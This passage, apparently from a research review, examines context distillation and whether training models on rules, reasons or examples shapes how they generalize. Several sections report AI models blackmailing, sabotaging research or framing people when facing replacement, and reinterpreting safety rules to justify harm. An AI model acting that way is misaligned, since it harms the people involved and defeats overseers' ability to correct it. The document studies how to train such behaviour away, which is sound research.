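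Forward KL is closely related to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If the shop fine-tuned the student on answers sampled from the teacher, it would on average minimize the same quantity. But a single demonstration shows only which token the teacher picked, while distillation also shows how probable the alternatives were. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that, with a training set of a given size, the student generalized well only if it learned from enough of the teacher's probabilities at each step.

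### Origins

The method comes from Anthropic. Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the behaviour of a model that had only learned to predict text, but it took up space in the context and added computation to every answer. They therefore trained the model to behave as if it had been given the prompt, using a large body of general text instead of users' requests. Because the prompt was a set of examples, context distillation did not begin as a way of training in a rule.

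The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many, but not all, of the tests. Both produced less toxic text than the original model, and the reductions were similar for the larger models. Paid workers who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that the distilled version was slightly worse. Anthropic used the technique again in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), storing the teacher's 50 most probable tokens at each position and training models of several sizes to match them.

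In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the method to step-by-step reasoning. Their teacher worked through a problem in a written scratchpad before answering, and they trained the student to give the final answer directly. A student can therefore learn to match a teacher's conclusions without going through the same steps. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) reviews this early work and reports that Snell and colleagues also distilled detailed task instructions, and that Choi and colleagues distilled short prompts such as a persona to play.

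### Learning from the student's own answers

In the original method, the student trains on text that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. A student might begin an answer with "I can refund", which the teacher would hardly ever write, and training on the teacher's answers would not have shown it how to recover. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy context distillation, which addresses this problem by having the student write the answers. The teacher, which sees the instruction, then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's answer, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

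The researchers tested the method on system prompts for answering medical questions and for recognising hateful or otherwise unsafe posts. The table gives the percentage of medical questions that each version of a model answered correctly.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction in the prompt | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
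| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

Every student did better than the prompted model it was meant to imitate, which may be partly because only the students had practised on similar questions. The advantage may also not hold up under other conditions. A later study, described below, built on the same code and used the same question sets, but with longer training and prompts optimised for each model. Averaged over the last three checkpoints, the student's score was below the prompted original's in seven of eight cases. A safer conclusion is that on-policy distillation comes close to matching the prompted model.

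A text can also help more in a teacher's prompt than in the prompt of the model that has to act. Ye and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write notes on solving mathematics problems. Smaller models became less accurate with the notes in their own prompts, but more accurate after distillation from the larger model with the notes in its prompt. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem in a game about household chores. Hints from a successful run ended with the winning action, such as putting an object where it belonged, and models often tried that action first, before picking up the object.

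Training a model on new behaviour can make it worse at other things, which researchers call forgetting. Ye and colleagues checked for this with IF-Eval, a test of following instructions such as formatting requirements. After a small model learned notes about a navigation game, its score fell from 67.3% to 67.1% with on-policy distillation and to 65.1% with the older method. The score of a larger model trained on mathematics barely fell with either method. When the researchers distilled the safety prompt into a 3-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation roughly preserved its medical accuracy, which was about four points higher than with the older method.

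In the later study, however, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the safety task fell substantially as a medical prompt was distilled into it with the on-policy method. So training the student on its own answers seems to reduce forgetting without reliably preventing it. These tests on new tasks measure whether the student has kept its other abilities, not whether it applies the distilled instruction to unfamiliar requests.

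### What the loss leaves open

The loss compares the student with the teacher only on the requests used in training, and only when the student's prompt lacks the instruction. If the shop distils its limit using ordinary refund requests, how the student handles the kettle depends on how fine-tuning generalizes, just as it would after training on transcripts. The mathematics by Dherin and colleagues also suggests that the student usually can't match the teacher perfectly on every request.

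Later edits to the instruction don't affect the student either. If the shop raises its limit to 150 dollars and edits the teacher's prompt, the student will still apply the old limit. As Charakorn and colleagues note, distillation is slow and has to be repeated whenever the source text changes. The shop could instead put the new limit in the student's prompt, but it would conflict with the old one in the weights, and the student may still apply the old one. In the company-policy experiment described earlier, trained models mostly failed when new rules overrode the old ones.

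But a model can still respond to updates after a policy has been trained in. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model on decision policies for answering questions about images, then changed the conditions and gave it the new ones in its prompt. With policies that included example images, their best version answered 85% of questions correctly both before and after the change. With text-only policies, its accuracy fell from 78% to 59%. Their method combined training on the policy text and worked answers with reinforcement learning, in which some of the practice answers came from a model that could see the policy. They didn't use the distillation loss, so the results don't show whether a model trained with it would respond to updates too.

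### Giving the instruction back

If a student model has absorbed an instruction, putting the instruction back in its context should not change its answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Context Returns* (2026), using on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task that covered medical questions, safety classification, two puzzle games and mathematics. In 8 of the 14, putting the instruction back both lowered accuracy and turned many of the student's correct answers into wrong ones. They call the proportion of correct answers that become wrong the harm rate.

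The table shows some of the largest effects and two exceptions. Each pair gives the percentage of correct answers or games won, first without the instruction and then with it. "Anchored" refers to the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Task and student | Before distillation | After distillation | After anchored distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0 → 73.2 | 74.8 → 65.3 | 74.7 → 75.3 |
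| Box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3 4B | 5.5 → 43.0 | 51.8 → 40.6 | 51.3 → 50.5 |
| Navigation game, Qwen3 4B | 65.6 → 75.8 | 63.8 → 52.6 | 69.5 → 65.4 |
| Safety classification, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.8 → 74.1 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 74.4 → 74.4 |
| Navigation game, Qwen3 1.7B taught by Qwen3 4B | 0.0 → 10.9 | 73.4 → 86.5 | 74.5 → 70.1 |

In the first row, the system prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 13 points and lowered the distilled model's by almost 10. In four of the eight cases where accuracy fell, it fell by about two points or less, and in the other four it fell by 9.5 to 18 points.

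Chance can also affect the harm rates in the games. For the medical and safety questions, the models always picked the most probable next token, so an answer couldn't change by chance, and the highest harm rate was 16%. In the games, the models chose their moves partly at random, so the same student might win one attempt and lose the next with identical prompts. The student in the third row won 53% of its games with the hints. If winning with the hints were unrelated to winning without them, about 47% of its earlier wins would have turned into losses. The measured harm rate was 41%, so much of it may be chance, and the drop in the number of wins is better evidence.

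One possible cause is that the instruction now counts twice. Suppose the original model refuses a borderline refund 5% of the time without the limit in its prompt and 30% of the time with it. The limit adds about 2.1 nats to the log-odds of refusing. A perfectly distilled student refuses 30% of the time without the limit. If reading the limit still adds 2.1 nats, the student will refuse 78% of the time when the shop puts the limit back in the prompt. The distillation loss for this student is zero, so training would not correct this.

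Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would help account for an apparently contrary result from Bhargava and colleagues, who often found that giving a distilled model its prompt again improved its performance. On a set of school mathematics problems, their model scored 1.4 points higher than Meta's published result for the prompted original. They interpret this as strengthening the prompt. Strengthening a prompt could help if it originally had too little effect, but do harm if it already had enough.

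The problem also appears with other training methods. On the hardest text-only policies, one model that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained answered 66% of questions correctly without the policy in its prompt and 35% with it. It still did much better than the original model, which scored 13% with the policy in its prompt.

### Anchoring to the answer without the instruction

The remedy that Wang, Chen and colleagues propose adds a second term to the loss. In training, the student's own probabilities without the instruction serve as an anchor, and the student learns to give similar probabilities when it does see the instruction:

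L(w) = KL( p(y | x; w), p(y | x, c; w₀) ) + β KL( p(y | x; w), p(y | x, c; w) )

The researchers treat the first set of probabilities in the second term as fixed, so this term changes only how the student behaves with the instruction. The number β, usually 0.5, sets the term's strength. Each training step requires one more pass through the model.

If the second term is small, returning the instruction can't change much. On average, it changes the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, by at most √(KL/2). For example, an average KL of 0.02 nats limits the average change to 10 percentage points.

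Anchoring reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 cases. Across all 14, the mean reduction was 7.2 percentage points and the median was under 4, with three of the game experiments accounting for about two thirds of the total reduction. Each experiment used a single training run. The main failure was in the last row of the table, where the ordinary student still benefited from the hints. Anchoring removed that benefit and raised the harm rate from 5.6% to 13.3%.

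In the one setting where the researchers trained the student to match the teacher both with and without the instruction, accuracy with the instruction dropped sharply early in training, then slowly recovered. The student's probabilities with and without the instruction can also both be fairly close to the teacher's and still differ from each other.

Anchoring makes the student consistent by teaching it to let the instruction change its answers as little as possible. A less obvious risk is that a student trained this way on a limit of 100 dollars might also respond less to a prompt that sets the limit at 150. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test altered instructions.

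### Whether a distilled rule is still the rule

These results suggest that distillation stores a rule's effects on a model's answers, not the rule itself. The student model may answer as if it had been given the rule, but it might not be able to state the rule, and seeing it in a prompt for the first time could disrupt its answers.

Liu and colleagues measured this gap between acting on a policy and knowing it in their company-policy experiment, which didn't use the distillation loss. With the fuller recipe, increasing the number of transcripts from 1,000 to 30,000 raised task success from 16% to 47%, while the model's score on questions about the policy fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. A company can read a prompt to check which rules its model follows, but it may learn little by asking a model trained this way.

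A disposition in the weights can also last longer than an instruction. Bhargava and colleagues found that models with a distilled persona kept to it at a nearly constant level through long conversations, while prompted models drifted from theirs. Similarly, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found that models trained on documents illustrating a set of principles held up better than prompted ones when a long text separated the instructions from a harmful request.

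There is little direct evidence about how distilled and prompted models behave on out-of-distribution requests. The long conversations provide some. Bhargava and colleagues also distilled a news headline about a typhoon in Japan, and the model recommended an umbrella to someone there who asked about going out. On 20 questions about two other headlines, a model with both headlines distilled into it got 77.5% right, and the prompted model got 80%. These are small tests of factual knowledge. None of these studies compares a prompted model with its distilled counterpart on requests that the instruction's writer did not foresee, such as the double charge for the kettle.

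None of them tests the two versions under changed incentives either. Distillation would suit the rock-paper-scissors comparison proposed earlier, because a student trained to match the tipped model's choices over the first 40 trials would behave like it until the reversal. After that, the student might switch to Alex sooner than the tipped model, because it would have no tip in its context telling it otherwise, unless it had simply learned to choose Sam. Training the student on the later trials as well would defeat the purpose, because it would learn to copy any insensitivity to the reversal that the tipped model showed.

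## Training on examples of good conduct and training on the reasons for it

Context distillation trains a model on whatever answers an instruction produces. Developers can also choose what those answers contain, or train the model on other kinds of text. Training material can just show what a model should do, state the rules it should follow, or explain the reasons for them. This choice affects how the resulting disposition generalizes.

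In most experiments on this question, researchers train the behaviour into the weights and then test the model without the rules in its prompt. These experiments therefore provide evidence about how training on descriptions compares with training on examples, and about what a good example contains, but not about how putting rules in the prompt compares with training the behaviour into the weights.

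### Refusals with and without reasons

After Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, the company looked for training that would stop it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the researchers measured how often a model took the harmful action in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

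The researchers began by training on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically. Despite the similarity to the tests, the misconduct rate fell only to 15%.

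The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the assistant's system prompt, and removed that instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers again discarded any transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the rest reduced misconduct to about 3%.

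This is a form of context distillation that uses sampled answers and a filter. Since the assistant avoided the harmful action in both sets of transcripts, the improvement must come from something else in the responses. In one transcript produced with the instruction, the assistant reasons that changing performance data would be falsification, and that it should instead criticise the unfair measure through proper channels. Without the instruction, the assistant more often carried on with the task and ignored the temptation.

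Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The evidence supports this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. A transcript they quote from the set without the instruction also gives a brief reason, that sabotage would compromise the assistant's integrity, so the two sets differ in how much reasoning they contain. The instruction probably changed the assistant's conduct too. Raising an objection is an action, and it gives a model an alternative to both sabotage and silence. A better test would train another model on the more effective transcripts with the explanations deleted and the actions kept.

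### Advice for people facing a dilemma

Training a model on near-copies of a test makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to its blackmail tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained after changing its methods.

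Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that did not resemble the test. In their best dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, responsible for the security of a power grid, asks whether automated defences should be able to do more without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

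| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, harmful responses removed | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, responses produced with the best instruction | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set produced in the same way | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

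Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score of the models compared on a broader automated test of misconduct, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to recognise a kind of scenario.

To make the advice data, Claude generated dilemmas from small parts of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. It drafted a user's request and revised it to sound more realistic. It then answered the request under an added instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better.

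Without that last step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than the original. Omitting the revision of users' requests raised the rate only to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. So conversations about dilemmas are not enough, even with an instruction to follow the constitution while answering them. The quality of the answers matters a great deal. The rewritten answers may have worked because their reasoning was better, but Claude was asked to make them match the constitution, so it could have changed the advice as well as the explanation.

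More varied training data also helps, even when the reasons it gives are no better. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to training conversations containing harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these conversations improved behaviour in the agentic tests somewhat faster than training on the plain chats alone.

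### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, other training might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of chats without tools, so it offered little guidance for an agent with access to a company's email. On their account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories.

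Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Its safety training seems to have become partly attached to the Claude character. Changing what a model expected of AI systems in general also improved its behaviour. A base model was trained on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act in line with the constitution, then given ordinary chat training. It misbehaved less than a model that had only the chat training, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

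The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. The researchers point out that behaviour continued to improve during later reinforcement learning, even in a model that had not been trained on the new material. But they had chosen tasks likely to reduce harmful conduct, so the result can't rule out that training in coding or other skills contributed to the problem.

Synthetic document training means training on generated stories, articles or reports about a model's behaviour. To produce a larger collection, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote documents of each subtype, and another copy of Claude revised them. Some were critical of the constitution, as some real documents would be. Training on a large collection of such documents, with an emphasis on stories about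 well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This reduction is proportionally smaller than the one from the advice, but the two results come from different starting points and tests. The documents also didn't show the model how to respond in a conversation. The stories can convey reasons as transcripts rarely do, because a narrator can describe how a character weighs a decision or handles criticism. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

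The researchers also turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats, possibly because models learn most of their facts from documents during pretraining. A chat may teach a model that the assistant says such things without teaching it that they are true.

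Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they did more than memorise it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this, so a model can learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

OpenAI got less encouraging results from stories about AI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, trained one copy of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well and explain why they avoided the alternative. It trained a second copy on documents in which AI systems behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

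The stories had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The three models' average scores on realistic agent tasks did not differ significantly, but on a blackmail test, the model trained on good behaviour did better than the one trained on bad behaviour. The models trained on either kind of document generally did at least as well as the one trained on neither, and they did substantially better on the blackmail test. Simply making AI misconduct a more prominent topic in training may therefore help. Kutasov and colleagues compared good stories with no stories, so this could also explain some of the improvement they found. Training another copy of their model on stories about badly behaved AI would help to settle this.

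### Identical examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives documents and demonstrations separate roles. A model specification, or model spec, is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave. The researchers first trained models on synthetic documents about a specification during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations showing the desired behaviour.

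Their simplest experiment used demonstrations of an assistant expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordable things, favour American things, or just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

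The copies generalized differently to subjects that never came up in the cheese conversations. The one with the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one with the American documents gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture.

Bayes' rule offers a rough way to understand this, although training doesn't literally calculate it:

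odds after the examples = odds before the examples × p(examples | affordability) / p(examples | America)

The odds compare affordability with American values as the explanation. The cheese preferences are about equally likely under both, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds set by the documents barely change. When examples contradict a description, the fraction is far from 1 and can outweigh the initial odds. This fits Meinke and Evans's result, in which statements about medical questions had little effect when demonstrations showed the opposite behaviour.

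The formula doesn't explain why copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations generalized less well, since it implies that the conversations add almost nothing to the choice between the two values. The conversations may have taught the model to express preferences that it had only read about. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeated the experiment on other models and found that the effects varied widely among them.

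Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment. Their specification about self-preservation explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model should be wary of reasoning that the end justifies the means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations with no tools, but in the tests an agent had to discover from a company's email that it might be replaced. The table gives average rates of misconduct.

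| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, which trains a model on examples in which it reasons before answering. Although the baseline's demonstrations already contained reasoning, adding the documents still brought a large improvement in Qwen2.5. Training on both documents and demonstrations also beat the baseline when the demonstrations used with the documents had no written reasoning. Training on documents alone did much worse than training on both.

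The advantage of adding documents shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents gave a better result at every size than the demonstrations alone. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, so the test could not show any further difference. Documents may then be a more efficient way to reach the same result, at least where good demonstrations are scarce. On Qwen2.5, they let the researchers use about 40 times fewer demonstrations, though this saving doesn't count the documents themselves.

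The tests were closer to these models' training than the difference in format suggests, because the specification was about self-preservation, which is the behavior the tests provoke. A general document like Claude's constitution has to work in situations it doesn't address so directly.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

The experiments so far leave open whether explanations help because they give reasons or because they add detail. Li and colleagues tested this with three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and the behaviour they required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. For each specification, they trained Qwen models on equal amounts of documents and demonstrations.

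The shop's refund limit shows how the three differ. The bare rule is "Never refund more than 100 dollars." A version with a reason might add that the limit exists because a person should check large payments for fraud. A version with subrules might say that the limit applies to each order and that correcting a duplicate charge doesn't count. The subrule settles the kettle case, but only because its author thought of duplicate charges. The reason might help with cases that nobody foresaw, although the model has to work out what it implies. For the kettle, the model might conclude that a person should check the payment or that an obvious billing error needs no check.

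Adding detail to the rules and adding reasons for them both reduced misconduct in the agentic tests, compared with the bare rules. Because more detailed rules helped, the experiment doesn't support the view that rules generalize badly whatever their form. The reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. For example, an agent with a rule to protect users might argue that the rule permits blackmail because users would suffer if the company replaced the agent.

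| Specification used in training | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Knowing the purpose of a rule seems to make a self-serving reading of it harder to defend, even though a model that knows the purpose also has more material for arguing that it justifies an exception. An agent can twist a bare instruction like "protect users", but this is harder when the instruction comes with an explanation of why an agent shouldn't be the judge of its own importance.

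The comparison is the most direct evidence on rules versus reasons, because it matches the length of the two fuller specifications and the amount of training. But it covers only one set of five rules, and the quality of the writing could matter as much as the type of content. In Qwen3, the results for subrules and reasons differ by only two percentage points. Policy misuse is also only one form of bad reasoning, so a large reduction in it may not mean an equally large reduction in harmful actions.

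### The choice between rules and judgment

Developers have had to choose between these approaches with little experimental evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with good judgment and sound values applied in context. Anthropic mostly chose judgment. Its previous constitution listed separate principles, but the company came to believe that models must understand why it wants certain behaviour to handle new situations.

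One argument for rules is that a detailed rule settles the cases it names, while a value such as fairness may be too vague to settle any of them. Rules are also easier to check. A shop that caps refunds at 100 dollars can search its records for larger ones, but someone would have to read the conversations to find out whether the model had used good judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that rules can make a model more predictable. Its constitution relies partly on judgment, but it also ranks priorities and sets hard constraints, as the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes.

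The case for judgment is that no list of rules anticipates everything, and a rule applied outside its purpose can do harm. The refund limit, for example, would do this if it stopped the shop from correcting the double charge for the kettle. The results on policy misuse add another argument, that a model may follow the rules themselves more faithfully when it knows their purpose.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on public, explicit guidance. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company publishes its Model Spec partly so that more people can understand and help shape AI. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it did so because models need good judgment in situations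 their instructions don't address.

This brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic's approach, though OpenAI has kept important rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Model Spec still has firm safety boundaries and a chain of command, which settles whose instructions take priority when they conflict. It dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to teach judgment, because an easy example fits many different principles, as the cheese preferences did.

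A written specification also differs from what a model learns. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec and that it is exploring ways to train the principles into its models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

A reader can check what a specification asks for, but can't tell from its wording how training a model on one part will affect its behaviour in another. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on one value changed others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values taken from Claude's constitution and measured how their adherence to other values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted the effect of one on the other (a correlation of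 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45). Rules can also have effects that their wording doesn't show once a developer trains them into the weights.

### Training a model to apply principles it has not seen

Developers can also leave the principles in the prompt and train the model to apply them better. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes one way to do this. In the earlier notation, the method adjusts w to raise the average of a score R(y; x, c), where the list of principles c changes from one training request to the next. The model can't do well by memorising one list, so it has to learn to use whatever list it receives.

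Reflect-Reasoning builds on *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses prompts alone. In *Reflect*, a model drafts an answer with the principles in its context, and is then prompted to check the draft against them and revise it if necessary. Reflect-Reasoning trains the model to write a draft, criticise it, decide whether to keep or revise it, and give a final answer, all in one response.

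In training, the model first imitates worked examples. GPT-4.1 wrote the criticisms and revisions in each example using 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125. Reinforcement learning then improves the quality of the reasoning. Another language model compares the revised answer with the draft, and the draft with what the untrained model would have written. Without the second comparison, the model could earn a high score by writing a bad draft and fixing it.

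The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 principles that had not appeared in training. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, a language model judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of untrained models given the same principles in the system prompt. The trained models also beat untrained models that were prompted to reflect. The table gives win rates against both kinds of untrained model, including on requests about finance and medicine, which had their own principles and were not part of the training.

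| Model | Against prompted reflection | Against prompted reflection, when both revised | Against a system prompt, finance | Against a system prompt, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | 70.2% | 84.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | 62.7% | 82.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 63.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | 82.4% | 90.5% |

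For the Olmo models, much of the gain over prompted reflection seems to come from revising more often. When both the trained and prompted versions revised their drafts, the trained Olmo models' advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The other three models kept a clear advantage, so they had also learned to revise better. Mistral gained almost nothing on finance.

Win rates can hide rare but serious failures, so Bell and colleagues also counted clear violations of individual principles. All five trained models committed fewer violations of the new principles than their untrained versions did with a system prompt. The reductions were less consistent in finance and medicine.

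The study also compares Reflect-Reasoning with training on fixed principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a model criticises and revises its answers to produce training data, and then learns to conform to principles chosen in advance. The researchers trained a copy of Olmo 3 7B this way. On the new principles, the judge preferred Reflect-Reasoning in about 77% of comparisons, whether or not the other model had the principles in its prompt. That model could not know the new principles without seeing them, so the comparison is fairer when both models could read them. Reflect-Reasoning then won 59% of the time on finance and 72% on medicine.

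The judge may favour the trained models somewhat. It chose them in 91% of the comparisons that human annotators also assessed, while the annotators chose them in 85%. The trained models' final answers were also about twice as long as those from prompted reflection, but win rates changed little when the researchers counted only comparisons where the trained model's answer was shorter.

Under this approach, the shop would keep its refund limit in the prompt, and training would affect how carefully the model applies it. But Bell and colleagues tested written answers to single requests, not agents that must choose between obeying a principle and completing a task. They also note that the method has no explicit way to rank the principles, which the model would need if the refund limit conflicted with an instruction to correct billing errors.

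## Trained-in principles under conflicting examples and rising costs

After developers train a model on documents about a principle, later training can undermine it. Among thousands of demonstration transcripts, some will show an agent doing the wrong thing, and rewards may favor behavior the principle forbids. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) tested what happens to a trained-in principle when a few examples contradict it or when following it requires a large sacrifice.

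The models' prompts normally contained no rules, so these experiments mainly compare training on descriptions with training on examples. One smaller test included the rules in the prompt.

### Choosing a crew

The models act as dispatch clerks in an invented world of sea trade. Each prompt lists one or more voyages and the crews that have bid for them, and the model assigns the crews. Every voyage pays a fixed amount, so choosing the cheapest crew makes the most profit. A clerk can instead follow a charter that has no rule about price. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages this week and has any specialty the voyage requires. Among qualified crews, the one with the fewest voyages this year gets the job. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with more deferrals this quarter, then to the one with the lower registry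 rank. Any of these seven clauses can decide a choice.

In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. The Kest crew, with a skill of 5, asks for a fee of 40 coins, 20 coins per sailor per day, and 65 coins for its specialty:

40 + 3 × 5 × 20 + 65 = 405 coins.

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, asks for 510 coins but has a skill of only 2. Kest is the cheapest crew and the only one skilled enough, so the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice. If Kest charged 44 coins per sailor per day, its bid would rise to 765, one and a half times Uvara's, which is about the average premium in the tests. The charter would still require Kest, but the profit motive would favour Uvara.

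The researchers trained some copies of base models on generated documents about dispatch clerks who follow the charter, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. These documents included manuals, incident reports and newspaper articles, and were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Control copies got only ordinary text. The researchers then trained all the copies to follow instructions in general, and finally fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which the answer only names the crew.

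### Two per cent of the examples

The table shows how often two of the models chose the charter's crew when the charter and the profit motive disagreed. The first column of results is for fine-tuning only on examples that fitted both motives. For the other two columns, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that fitted only one motive.

| Model and documents | Ambiguous examples only | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
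|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, ordinary text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B, charter | 75% | 5% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ordinary text | 43% | 10% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B, profit | 12% | 3% | 78% |

The documents largely determined which motive the models acted on when the examples were ambiguous, but most of that influence disappeared after 164 contrary examples. Training GLM-4.5-Air on about five times as many charter documents only increased how often it followed the charter after the contrary examples from 13% to 17%. The copy trained on profit documents was more resistant to contrary examples. After 164 examples favouring the charter, it still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (46% to 38%).

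The result is less strange than it looks, because the 2% of examples that distinguished the two motives all favoured profit. The other 98% fit both motives, so they give no evidence about which one to adopt. Suppose that, when the motives conflict, a clerk who follows the charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake once in 50 cases, while a profit-seeking clerk nearly always picks it. By Bayes' rule, each conflicting example then adds ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, to the log-odds in favour of profit. The 164 examples together add about 640 nats, which would outweigh any reasonable initial confidence in the charter.

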